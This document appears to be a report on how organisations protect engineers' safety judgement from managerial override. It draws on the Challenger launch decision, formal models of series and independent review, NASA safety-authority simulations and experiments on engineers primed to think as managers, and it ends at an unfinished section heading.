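# Organisational structures that protect engineers' safety judgement against managerial override

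## Who decides whether a hazardous product is safe enough to release

Anyone who builds a rocket, an aircraft, a reactor or a powerful AI model must decide whether it is safe enough to use. Release authority is the power to make that decision. In most organisations the engineers know best what might go wrong, but the managers who decide are also responsible for the delivery date and the budget. Those managers, from the project office upwards, form the product line. An override is a decision by someone with managerial authority to proceed although the engineers have judged the product unsafe.

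Organisations guard against bad overrides in two main ways. Some give the safety decision to an independent role, meaning that people outside the product line appoint, pay, fund and direct whoever holds it. Others use a hybrid role, in which one person is responsible for both the technical safety judgement and delivery. They hope that a manager trained as an engineer will understand the engineers' concerns. A telephone call in January 1986 is a useful first case for comparing the two, because many of the people on it later had to explain themselves in public.

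### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida on the morning of 28 January 1986, with a forecast temperature of about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two booster rockets against hot gas. On the evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that built the boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA managers at Kennedy and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster project. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the call from testimony for its 1986 report.

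Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that a cold O-ring hardens and seals late; he compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. After the coldest launch so far, with O-rings at 53°F, he had found jet-black grease between the seals. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, nonetheless recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who managed the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against that advice. George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

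At that point Thiokol in effect held a veto, the power to stop a step that others have approved, but it gave this up within the hour. Its staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, said that a management decision was necessary and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". According to Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center, Mason had just asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Kilminster went back on the line with a recommendation to launch and, at NASA's request, signed and faxed it. His signature was a sign-off, a recorded approval without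 which work may not go on to the next step. The next day a booster joint failed, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Mason asked Lund, his chief engineer, to overrule his own engineering judgement, which is possible when one person is both an engineer and a manager. Lund's explanation to the commissioners was that the burden of proof had shifted. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening its engineers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not.

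Such a shift matters because an organisation can err either by releasing an unsafe product or by holding back a safe one. When the evidence is inconclusive, as everyone agreed it was here, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had some reason to worry about needless holds. He thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight, and that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April.

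Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had chosen not to take the dispute to the next level of the programme, and Mulloy considered it resolved at his own level. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the call. The NASA managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. He had no effective formal way to take a technical disagreement above the manager who decided it (a dissent route). The launch director, who did not hear of the dispute, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known.

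### Vaughan's objection

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started with much the same belief but abandoned it over years of archival research. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct, then found that the supposed violations she examined followed NASA's rules.

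Waivers were one of Vaughan's examples. A waiver is a recorded permission to depart from a technical requirement. In 1985, after hot gas had badly eroded the O-rings of a nozzle joint, NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore". Vaughan explains that at NASA the constraint required an extra review, and the waiver was the signed document that closed that review.

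Vaughan's larger point is that engineers and managers together came to accept the O-ring damage. Year after year, the boosters came back with damaged O-rings. Each time, the engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and the next safe landing made that judgement a precedent. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who on 27 January opposed the launch had prepared the earlier assessments that let the shuttle fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), to which Vaughan contributed, found the same pattern behind the loss of a second shuttle. Congress had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) blamed several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.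 It treated poor communication as a lesser problem because information about the bad joint had reached every level of shuttle management.

The claim that nobody broke a rule is too strong, however. NASA's own procedures required project offices to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the Presidential Commission found that Marshall had not done so. The House Committee on Science and Technology added that Reinartz's failure to report the teleconference "may have violated" the policy on readiness reviews. Allinson (1998) goes further in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book. He argues that even if the rules did not require the middle managers to tell their superiors, a dispute that intense about seven lives was not routine business, and following the rules does not excuse silence about it. Boisjoly also disliked Vaughan's account and told her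 that she made the engineers sound like puppets.

The two sides also disagree about how many engineers wanted to stop the launch. Boisjoly testified that only the managers in the Utah room spoke for launching. Vaughan counts fifteen working engineers on the call and notes that the inquiry took testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. Both can be right, because the call joined three sites and Boisjoly was describing only one of them. Hardy testified that he consulted his key advisers at Marshall during the break and that none of them read the data differently from him.

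A veto cannot help if its holder shares the mistaken view, so much depends on whether Vaughan is right about the shared view. Hardy belonged to Marshall's engineering directorate, not to the shuttle project office, and he testified that he would have respected a refusal from Thiokol, but he did not think the engineers' argument was good. If NASA had given someone like him a veto over every flight in 1985, he would have read the same charts as everyone else and let the shuttle fly.

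Organisational structure may still have mattered. By the evening of 27 January, a group of engineers at Thiokol no longer believed the joint was an acceptable risk. They had persuaded their vice-president to recommend against launching, but he reversed his position after his superior asked him to think as a manager rather than an engineer. An independent role might well have saved that recommendation. In the years before, when hardly anyone dissented, the shuttle programme needed someone to analyse the joint afresh, and a power to refuse launch would have added little.

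### Five arrangements, from weakest to strongest

NASA had its own safety staff in 1986, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission noticed only after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned them. Employing safety specialists therefore does little on its own to prevent an unsafe release. It matters more how hard it is for the managers responsible for the product to proceed against the specialists' judgement, and the common arrangements differ considerably in this respect.

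| Arrangement | Who judges safety | How the product line can still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A specialist or panel without power of decision | By disregarding the advice |
| Hybrid manager-engineer | One person who also answers for delivery | By that person's own change of mind |
| Matrix | An engineer with two bosses, one in the product line and one in a technical department | By winning over the technical boss, or keeping the matter from him |
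| Independent sign-off | An approver whom people outside the product line appoint, pay, fund and direct | By appeal to an executive who stands above both |
| Veto by a board or outside body | People whom the organisation's executives cannot overrule | Only if the board or body relents |

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had a purely advisory role. Congress created it after the Apollo fire of 1967 to review safety studies and advise the head of the agency. It had at most nine members, up to four of whom could come from NASA. The Presidential Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the design of the booster joint. A panel like this can be well informed and widely respected, but a busy manager faces no consequences for failing to consult it.

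The hybrid engineer-manager ranks one step higher because he can make the decision. A manager who understands the joint can tell a serious objection from a nervous one, and he can weigh an unsafe release against a needless hold without sending papers between departments. But Lund dropped his objection to the launch after Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and experimenters have since tested whether such a prompt changes what people decide. When a manager overrides his own engineering judgement, the override is also hard to detect afterwards. Had Mason openly overruled Lund, the record would have shown that Thiokol's vice-president of engineering opposed the launch. Instead, NASA received a fax in which Thiokol recommended it.

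In a matrix organisation, an engineer or project manager reports to the project for the work and to a home department or centre for its quality. The second boss should provide a check, but each boss can assume that a problem is the other's responsibility. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, was the second boss of Reinartz, who reported to the shuttle programme and only kept Lucas informed. At five in the morning on the day of the Challenger launch, Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against flying below 53°F. He also saw Kilminster's fax, concluded that the parties had settled the issue, and told nobody in the launch chain because that was "not the reporting channel". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that NASA's matrix had failed as a check on the fatal defects of both Challenger and Columbia.

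When a release requires independent sign-off, nobody has to remember to consult the approver, because work stops until the approver signs. In the fullest form of this arrangement, the approver is also a technical authority, a person or office that owns the technical requirements and decides on exceptions to them. At Marshall, by contrast, the manager of the booster project granted the six waivers.

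A board or an outside regulator with a veto goes beyond this only in that no chief executive can reverse its decision. The ranking measures the power to stop a release, not the quality of the judgement behind it, and the most powerful bodies are often the furthest from the hardware.

### What independence consists of

Thiokol shows that a place on the organisation chart is a poor guide to independence. The company was outside NASA, and Hardy had said that its refusal would stop the launch, so it would rank near the top of the table above. But NASA was its major customer, and its refusal lasted about half an hour. Calling a role independent therefore involves several claims, and one can check each separately.

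The independence of the person who decides on release depends first on who can appoint, promote or remove them. At Marshall the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. At Kennedy most of the safety offices answered to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready. The Presidential Commission concluded that both centres had put their safety offices under the organisations whose work those offices were supposed to check.

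The people who choose a safety officer need not be the ones who control his salary or the size of his staff. In its 1986 report, the Presidential Commission called for a strong central authority for safety. According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, the recommended office was to have its own funds, have direct authority over every safety body in the agency, and report to the head of NASA without going through the shuttle programme. NASA set up the headquarters office, but each centre kept a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it oversaw.

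Someone must also pay for the analysis. A safety officer with a secure salary but no laboratory can only comment on other people's tests. Vaughan lists this among the weaknesses of NASA's internal safety organisation, which could not run its own tests to challenge an existing assessment. The engineers at Thiokol had a similar problem. Boisjoly told the teleconference that he had been trying since October to get data on how O-rings spring back in the cold, but he had no numbers to give when the others asked for them.

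Vaughan's objection applies most strongly to the supply of information, which is perhaps the easiest part to overlook. The outside advisory panel was independent of the shuttle programme, but it rarely inspected and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. Inside the agency, the evidence shrank as it moved up. Vaughan describes readiness reviews that began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments but had been reduced to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Marshall issued monthly lists of open problems throughout 1984 and 1985, but none of them went to the managers at the next level. Reviewers who depend on the product line for their facts will tend to adopt its opinion, whatever their formal powers.

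The last consideration is who can reverse a refusal and whether they must do so in writing. At Thiokol, four managers could overrule the engineers in a closed discussion. Nobody polled the engineers or asked them to sign anything, and Boisjoly first saw the final chart the next day. Even a rule requiring the managers to record the engineers' dissent would have put it in front of Lucas at five in the morning. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of them opposed it, though he said this after the accident.

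### Why accident counts cannot settle the matter

A comparison of these arrangements must establish which one, for the same kind of hazard, allows fewer unsafe releases without causing an intolerable number of needless holds. Counting accidents under each arrangement does not establish this, first of all for an arithmetical reason.

Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Allinson reports that NASA's management put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, put it at about 1 in 100. If each flight carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of *n* flights without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of 24 safe flights is therefore about 79 per cent on Feynman's figure and almost 100 per cent on the management's. The safe record was reassuring, but it was nearly as likely under a risk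 a thousand times greater than management's estimate.

Comparing two organisations by their losses is harder still. Suppose an independent sign-off halves the risk of losing a vehicle, from 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 200, and each organisation flies a hundred times. The organisation without the sign-off still has a 37 per cent chance of losing no vehicles, while the one with it has a 39 per cent chance of losing at least one. Anyone judging by losses alone could easily pick the wrong organisation as the safer one. NASA's two shuttle losses came 17 years apart, and budgets, staff and contractors had changed in that time along with the safety offices, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the safety offices.

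The other difficulty is that a prevented accident leaves little trace. Vaughan observes that whatever mistakes the reforms after *Challenger* averted were no longer visible once *Columbia* was lost. If Lund had stood by the recommendation against launching *Challenger*, the launch would have slipped to a warmer day. The files would contain a chart with a disputed limit of 53°F, a record of an engineer's fear that he could not quantify, and a project manager's complaint about waiting until April. Nobody could have shown that the delay had saved seven lives. Delays were also common. NASA had already put off this launch three times and the flight before it seven times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a delay of two months. Some of those delays may have prevented a disaster and others were surely needless, but the launch record does not distinguish between them.

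Inquiries widen the gap because investigators start from a disaster and work back to the warnings. They seldom examine an override after which the product worked. Boisjoly told the commissioners that managers had a right to hear an engineer and then decide otherwise, and that he had seen this happen at many companies, but he did not say how those other decisions turned out.

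## What formal models predict about separate and combined roles

Formal models can predict how separate and combined roles would perform if reviewers behaved in a specified way, whereas accident records cannot show which arrangement lets through fewer unsafe products. Political scientists and economists have built such models for decades. Some combine the errors of several reviewers, while others assume that reviewers look hard for a fault only if the benefit to them outweighs the effort.

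### Approvals in series and in parallel

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplicate offices in a government are not always wasteful, because one can catch what another misses. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended the idea to cover both unsafe releases and needless holds, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. Once both errors count, the arrangement of the offices matters. In a series arrangement, every reviewer must approve a product, while in a parallel arrangement, any one reviewer's approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, had already compared the two structures as ways of choosing economic projects, calling them hierarchy and polyarchy.

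Suppose each of two reviewers passes an unsafe product with probability 0.2 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1, and that their mistakes are independent. In series, the pair releases a product only if both reviewers pass it, so it releases an unsafe product with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and blocks a safe one with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. In parallel, the pair releases a product if either reviewer passes it, so it releases an unsafe product with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

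| Arrangement | Chance of releasing an unsafe product | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Three reviewers, any two must approve | 0.104 | 0.028 |
| Both must approve, but the second copies the first half the time | 0.12 | 0.145 |

An independent sign-off adds a second gate in series with the managers' own decision, so a proposal must pass both. A company can believe it has this arrangement when in practice the gates are in parallel and passing either one is enough. At Thiokol, the managers' approval was enough even though the engineers had refused theirs.

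The value of a second reviewer depends on how common unsafe products are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 10 products in every 1,000 are unsafe, one reviewer releases 2 of them and holds back 99 safe ones. Two reviewers in series release 0.4 unsafe products on average and hold back about 188 safe ones. The second reviewer therefore causes about 56 needless holds for each unsafe release prevented. That is worthwhile if a hold means waiting for a warmer day and an unsafe release kills a crew, but probably not if the fault is a loose lid on a kettle.

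Reviewers also cost money. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost, and worked out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. In the table, three reviewers deciding by majority make fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer alone. But majority rule takes away the safety engineer's veto, since two colleagues can outvote an engineer who is right.

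In principle, an organisation could add reviewers until it almost never erred. The Moore–Shannon theorem in engineering shows that a completely reliable system can be built from enough unreliable parts. Sah (1991) points out in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that this requires an infinite number of parts, and so an infinite cost.

### When the second reviewer is not independent

The figure of 0.04 holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. A backup can easily fail together with the part it backs up. Each booster joint on *Challenger* had two O-rings so that the second could seal if the first did not, but the cold stiffened both.

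Suppose the second reviewer examines the product himself half the time and otherwise signs whatever the first has signed. An unsafe product that has passed the first reviewer then passes the second with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the pair releases an unsafe product with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chance of holding back a safe product falls from 0.19 to 0.145. The second review therefore prevents half as many unsafe releases, and holds back half as many additional safe products, as it would if he always examined the product himself.

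The second reviewer could instead be fully independent, with a manager overriding half of his vetoes at random. Of the unsafe products, a share of 0.04 passes both reviewers. The second reviewer vetoes another 0.16 that the first passed, but the manager overrides half of these vetoes, which releases a further 0.08. The total is again 0.12, and the chance of holding back a safe product is again 0.145. An independent reviewer whom managers override half the time is therefore exactly as effective as one who rubber-stamps half of the products. However, the organisation with overrides would have twice as many vetoes on record, and an investigator could check how the overridden ones turned out.

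If a manager knows the technology well enough to override three-quarters of the mistaken vetoes and only a quarter of the correct ones, the chance of releasing an unsafe product falls to 0.08 and the chance of holding back a safe one to about 0.12. Both are lower than with random overrides, which is an argument for appointing engineers as managers. If a single hybrid manager's knowledge of the product halves both of his error rates, to 0.1 for unsafe products and 0.05 for safe ones, he does better than the pair in which one reviewer copies the other half the time. Two independent reviewers would still release fewer than half as many unsafe products as he does. His advantage over the first pair also assumes that responsibility for delivery does not affect his judgement. A manager who badly wants to ship will pass more products, both safe and unsafe.

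Reviewers may copy each other for several reasons, and the remedies differ. A reviewer who has only the product line's charts needs his own tests and data. Another may see the fault but depend on the project for his next posting, a problem economists call capture. Better data would do little to help him, but a different employer might.

A second check can also make the people doing the first one careless, because they know that someone else will check. Suppose the managers relax and pass half of all unsafe products instead of a fifth. If the reviewer after them is fully independent, the organisation still releases only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the unsafe products. If the reviewer copies the managers' decision half the time, it releases 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is worse than the 0.20 released by one careful reviewer working alone. With a reviewer who copies this often, the managers' error rate need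 only rise above a third for the extra check to do harm. If both reviewers rely on each other and each passes half of the unsafe products, a quarter of them reach the public, which is also worse than with one careful reviewer.

### Who looks for the bad news

The error rates so far have been fixed, but a reviewer's error rate depends on how hard they look. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, modelled how to reward people for looking and found a reason to give opposing causes to different people, as courts do with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate and extend the model.

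A decision maker can choose option A, option B or the status quo. There may be a good argument for A and, independently, for B. She adopts an option if evidence turns up for it alone, and keeps the status quo if evidence turns up for both or neither. She hires agents to search for evidence, but can only enforce contracts that pay according to her final decision, not the agents' effort or the evidence they find.

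Suppose that investigating either cause takes an agent one unit of effort and turns up evidence with probability 0.3. A single agent responsible for both causes earns a bonus whenever the decision moves to A or B. If he investigates one cause, he earns the bonus with probability 0.3. If he investigates both, the probability rises only to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, because he sometimes finds evidence on both sides and the findings cancel out. The second investigation adds 0.12, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3 units, to make it worth the effort. His expected pay is then 3.5 units for two units of effort. Two agents with one cause each, paid when their own side wins, need a bonus of only 1/0.21, or about 4.8 units. Their expected pay totals two units, which just covers their effort. If the probability of finding evidence is one half or more, no bonus of this kind will make a single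 agent investigate both causes.

In a safety decision, the two opposing causes are that the product is ready and that it has a hidden fault. A hybrid manager, who is responsible for investigating both, gains nothing by finding a fault that would cancel the case for release he has already assembled. This is true even if he has no bias towards release, as long as his rewards depend on the decision and he earns nothing for time spent undermining his own work.

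Most release decisions have only two options, release or hold, and it then matters which is the default. Beniers and colleagues note that a decision maker who leans towards the status quo would first want to hear the case for change, and would pay someone to look for objections only if that case was strong enough to need an answer. When the default is to hold, the product line must first show that the product is ready, and the safety reviewer then challenges that case. At the Challenger teleconference, by contrast, the default had become to launch.

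Taking turns also keeps the decision maker from overpaying the agents, which is the main result of *Sequential Advocacy*. If both agents search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win the decision and can at best restore the status quo. To keep her searching, the decision maker must also pay agents when the status quo is kept, so some of the money goes to agents who have done nothing. If one agent finishes before the other begins, the second agent's reward can depend on what the first has found, which makes this overpayment unnecessary. However, the decision then takes longer, or the agents investigate less in the same time. An independent review that begins after the project has made its case works this way, and project managers are right when they complain that it slows them down.

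The model assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence, which is not true in many companies. Managers at Marshall, for example, kept the launch constraints on the boosters from the next level up. Beniers and colleagues cite earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts on parties that can hide what they know. In that work, even a decision maker who draws no conclusions from silence learns more when the parties have opposing interests, because each has a motive to disclose what the other would leave out. This helps only if the party arguing for safety has its own access to the facts.

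The other assumption is that each agent gains when the evidence supports his side. A safety engineer on a secure salary is independent of the product line, which removes one reason to overlook faults. But if his pay and standing are the same whether or not he finds a fault, only conscience and professional pride motivate him to search, so the organisation must also give him a reason to do so.

### An engineer who expects to lose

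A manager may overrule a safety engineer who has found a fault. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, examined how the prospect of being overruled affects a subordinate's work beforehand. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. A boss with formal authority who knows little about the matter will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes, because she might choose worse on her own. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

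In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is good. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the chance by working harder. The subordinate's favourite project is worth *b* to him. The boss's favourite is worth only β*b* to him on average, where β, between 0 and 1, measures how far her choices suit him. If both are informed, whoever has formal authority chooses his or her favourite project.

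If the boss decides, the subordinate's discovery matters only when she has found nothing herself, so it is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him, where *E* is the probability that she finds an answer and *b* is his benefit from getting the option he prefers. If he decides, he gets *b* when he is informed and can fall back on her suggestion when he is not, so the discovery is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*, where β is the probability that her suggestion is also the option he prefers. With *E* = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the discovery is worth 0.5*b* when the boss decides and 0.8*b* when the subordinate does. People work harder when they have more to gain, so an engineer who expects a manager to overrule him investigates less. A boss who has given away the decision gains less from being informed, so she does less checking of her own. Delegating the decision therefore gives the organisation more initiative from its engineers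 but less control over what they choose.

Aghion and Tirole explain why this result differs from the effect of ordinary inspection, which usually makes people behave better. When everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking improves conduct. But when the task is to discover something that nobody yet knows, a boss who does more of the discovering herself leaves the subordinate less to gain. An inspector measuring welds against a drawing is doing the first kind of work, while an engineer trying to work out how rubber behaves in the cold is doing the second.

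In this model, technically expert managers therefore have a drawback. A manager who knows more can act on her own view more often, so her engineers gain less by investigating, although their investigations also matter less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should keep the decisions she understands very well from experience, and that delegation makes more sense where initiative is important. On that reasoning, a hybrid manager suits a familiar hazard, while a new technology calls for engineers who can decide without her. Another of their arguments supports the hybrid role more generally. An owner can delegate decisions to a middle manager whose aims lie between her own and those of the staff. The staff then have less reason to fear being overridden and show more initiative, while the owner gives up less control than if she let them decide. An engineer promoted into management might fit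 that description if he keeps some of his old loyalties, but the example of Lund, who was told to swap his engineering hat for a management one, suggests that it can take little to make him set them aside.

An expected override also affects what people tell their managers. Suppose an engineer has early information that would make it easier for the manager to investigate. If the engineer has the right to decide, he always gains by sharing it, because a better-informed manager gives him a better suggestion to fall back on. If the manager has that right, sharing makes her more likely to impose her own choice, and the engineer gains only if β is greater than *e*. With β = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, he does better to keep quiet. When their aims differ this much, a manager who keeps the power to override may have less information to use when deciding.

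A footnote in the paper describes an important exception, which weakens the case for giving every safety engineer a veto. Delegation can make a subordinate work less if he has an option that harms the boss but that he knows will suit him without any investigation. He can always choose that option, so he has less reason to look for a better one. For a safety officer, the most obvious such option is refusal. If refusing never hurts him, and a bad approval could end his career, he can refuse without investigating. Suppose such a refusal is worth 0.7*b* to him. An investigation then adds only 0.3*b*, less than the 0.5*b* it was worth when he had no authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling out the harmful option in advance where possible, or otherwise giving the boss a veto that applies only in certain cases. In a safety organisation, this might mean that a refusal stands only if the officer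 gives technical grounds for it.

In one modelled arrangement, between full delegation and none, the subordinate goes ahead without permission and the boss finds it difficult to reverse him, so she intervenes only when a great deal is at stake. An organisation can make overrides harder in similar ways, for example by requiring the manager to sign a written reason or to take the matter to an executive above both sides. Splitting authority between several superiors who must all agree before they intervene has a related effect. A matrix organisation would protect an engineer's judgement in this way if both of his bosses had to consent to an override.

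The model's weakest assumption for this report's purposes is that the boss knows whether she is informed. In the model, an uninformed boss defers to her engineers because she realises that she might choose badly. By the same logic, she should be more likely to defer when a decision is rushed, since she has no time to investigate. The decision at the Challenger teleconference was rushed, but the managers overrode the engineers. They had seen years of charts about the O-rings and thought they understood them. A manager who mistakes familiarity for knowledge will override her engineers as often as an informed one, and in the model's terms they will become just as discouraged.

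### A simulated safety authority at NASA

These models describe a single decision or a fixed set of rules, but a safety office has to last for decades. After the loss of *Columbia*, NASA planned an Independent Technical Authority, separate from the projects, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated how such an authority might fare. They used system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that change one another over time. Some of these effects form balancing loops, which push a quantity back towards its old level, and others form reinforcing loops, which push it further in the direction it is already moving.

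Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, ran a first, simple comparison of the shuttle programme with and without the authority, and found that risk was lower with it. But they represented the authority by assuming that highly regarded people would make the safety decisions and have more power, that staff would report problems without fear, and that reviewers would judge proposed repairs without bias. Much of the reduction in risk therefore follows from these assumptions. The more informative result is that risk kept rising over time even under such generous assumptions, because the shuttles aged and people grew complacent.

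NASA then asked the group to help assess its actual plan. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) gave the authority its own part of the model, in which its credibility could rise or fall with its workload, its staff and the quality of the safety analyses it received. They ran 200 simulations of 1,000 months each, randomly varying the authority's settings in each run by up to 30 per cent either side of a baseline.

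In more than 75 per cent of the runs, the authority had lasting success. Its credibility climbed quickly, slipped as people began to regard safety as a solved problem, then settled at a level that kept risk low for decades. In the other runs, its credibility rose similarly at first but then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent. The 75 per cent is a share of simulated runs, not the probability that a real authority would last, and it depends on a baseline that the modellers drew from NASA's plan and their own experience of the agency. A baseline with less money or fewer staff would presumably have produced more collapses.

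The collapses are the more useful result, because they follow from a mechanism that one can look for in a real organisation. *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis for NASA's Constellation* (Dulac, Owens and colleagues, 2007) traces them to combinations of settings such as too few resources and no power over operational decisions. An independent authority in that position achieves little, so it loses prestige. Able engineers no longer want to work there, its judgements get worse, and it loses more prestige. Past a certain point this reinforcing loop dominates, and accidents follow. Managers then give safety more money, but by then few people listen to the authority. Its staff have more problems than they can handle and begin to issue waivers in large numbers to keep the shuttle flying, as the booster manager did in 1985.

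Overwork can cause similar damage. When incidents increase, the authority's investigators at first keep up by working faster, which forms a balancing loop. As the load grows, their investigations become less thorough and the repairs less effective. Eventually they cannot attend to every case in time, and the backlog becomes self-reinforcing. Dulac and colleagues saw this as a reason to spread technical decisions among more people. It also complicates the simple model of a gate in series, because a reviewer's error rate depends on how many products are waiting for review.

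The group also looked for early signs of trouble. A growing pile of waivers was a poor warning, because in the simulation it appeared only once risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation responded sooner. Another promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since people inside an organisation know which jobs carry prestige.

The 2007 report also used a new model of the programme to develop NASA's next spacecraft to estimate how a powerful safety organisation would affect cost and schedule. The modellers drew on interviews with 44 NASA employees. In the model, giving safety staff more influence greatly improved safety and made cost and schedule slightly worse. Enforcing the schedule very aggressively changed the completion time by less than 2 per cent but considerably harmed safety. Giving safety work a higher priority saved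 money, because good advice early in the design reduced later rework. These results depend on the relationships the modellers built in, but they give a reason to doubt that safety work always takes time away from the rest of the project.

Perhaps the most telling finding was that, although the plan promised independence, the senior engineers who held the authority could be free of all pressure from the project and still base their decisions on the work of people who were not. These engineers, known as technical warrant holders, had their own budgets and line of management. The "trusted agents" who carried out assignments for them did not. The agents also worked for the projects, and heavier demands from either side could make them less alert to safety problems. The authority's performance also depended on safety analyses produced by employees outside it, at NASA and its contractors.

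## Experiments and statistics on independent checkers and expert managers

The group that simulated NASA's safety authority had to assume how reviewers behave when they depend on the people whose work they check. Researchers have measured this behaviour directly in a few settings. Only one of the studies below involved engineers who were also managers. The others come from polluting factories, banks and hospitals, so applying them to a rocket launch requires some argument.

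### Engineers cued to think as managers

When Jerald Mason told Robert Lund to change hats before the *Challenger* launch, he assumed that one person can hold two professional outlooks and switch between them on request. *Different hats, different obligations* (Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues, 2012) tested that assumption on people who had two occupations within a single job.

In one experiment, people who were both engineers and managers wrote about a time when they had acted as a manager, a time when they had acted as an engineer, or both. They then judged whether it was acceptable to give an illegal gift to win a market. Over 50 per cent of those who had written only as managers found it possibly acceptable, against 13 per cent of those who had written only as engineers. Since all the participants held both roles, these two groups differed mainly in which role they had just been thinking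 about.

Leavitt and colleagues explain this by treating an occupation as a store of knowledge, including moral obligations, that people carry without much awareness and that their surroundings can activate. Some of these obligations are absolute and hold whoever is affected, while others depend on the person's relationship to a particular party. An engineer's duty not to endanger the public would be absolute, while a manager's duty to look after the firm's customers would depend on that relationship. The researchers also ran a second experiment, with 128 army medics, who are both soldiers and health workers, and a field study. In all three studies, the occupation that was active in people's minds influenced their moral judgements in the direction the theory predicted.

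An engineer who becomes a manager probably keeps his technical understanding, but the experiment suggests that his use of it depends on which role he has in mind. Other people can influence that, since whoever calls the meeting can describe the matter as a technical question or a management decision. In the earlier numerical example, a hybrid manager's expertise halved his chance of passing an unsafe product, from 0.2 to 0.1. A cue that doubled that chance would cancel the advantage. The cue in the experiment roughly quadrupled the share of people willing to consider the gift.

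If a short writing exercise can move people towards the manager's view, another can presumably move them back. A company with hybrid managers could ask each one to write down a technical judgement, as an engineer, before anyone mentions the schedule. This would take almost no time or money. But their superiors would still control most of the cues they met at work, and giving a technical judgement first may not be enough, since Lund had already given his when Mason spoke to him.

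The experiment was about a gift rather than safety. The gift was illegal, so there was a right answer, and the managers' outlook led people away from it. When the evidence about a hazard is unclear, the same outlook might prevent some needless holds as well as cause some unsafe releases. The participants were also judging an imaginary case, with no pressure from a superior or a customer. Real pressure could have a much stronger effect than a writing exercise, or a weaker one, since people may resist influence when they notice it. The experiment also included nobody in an independent role. It exposes a weakness of hybrid roles, but a full-time safety engineer whose next posting depends on the project might give way just as easily for a different reason.

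### Auditors whom the plants no longer chose

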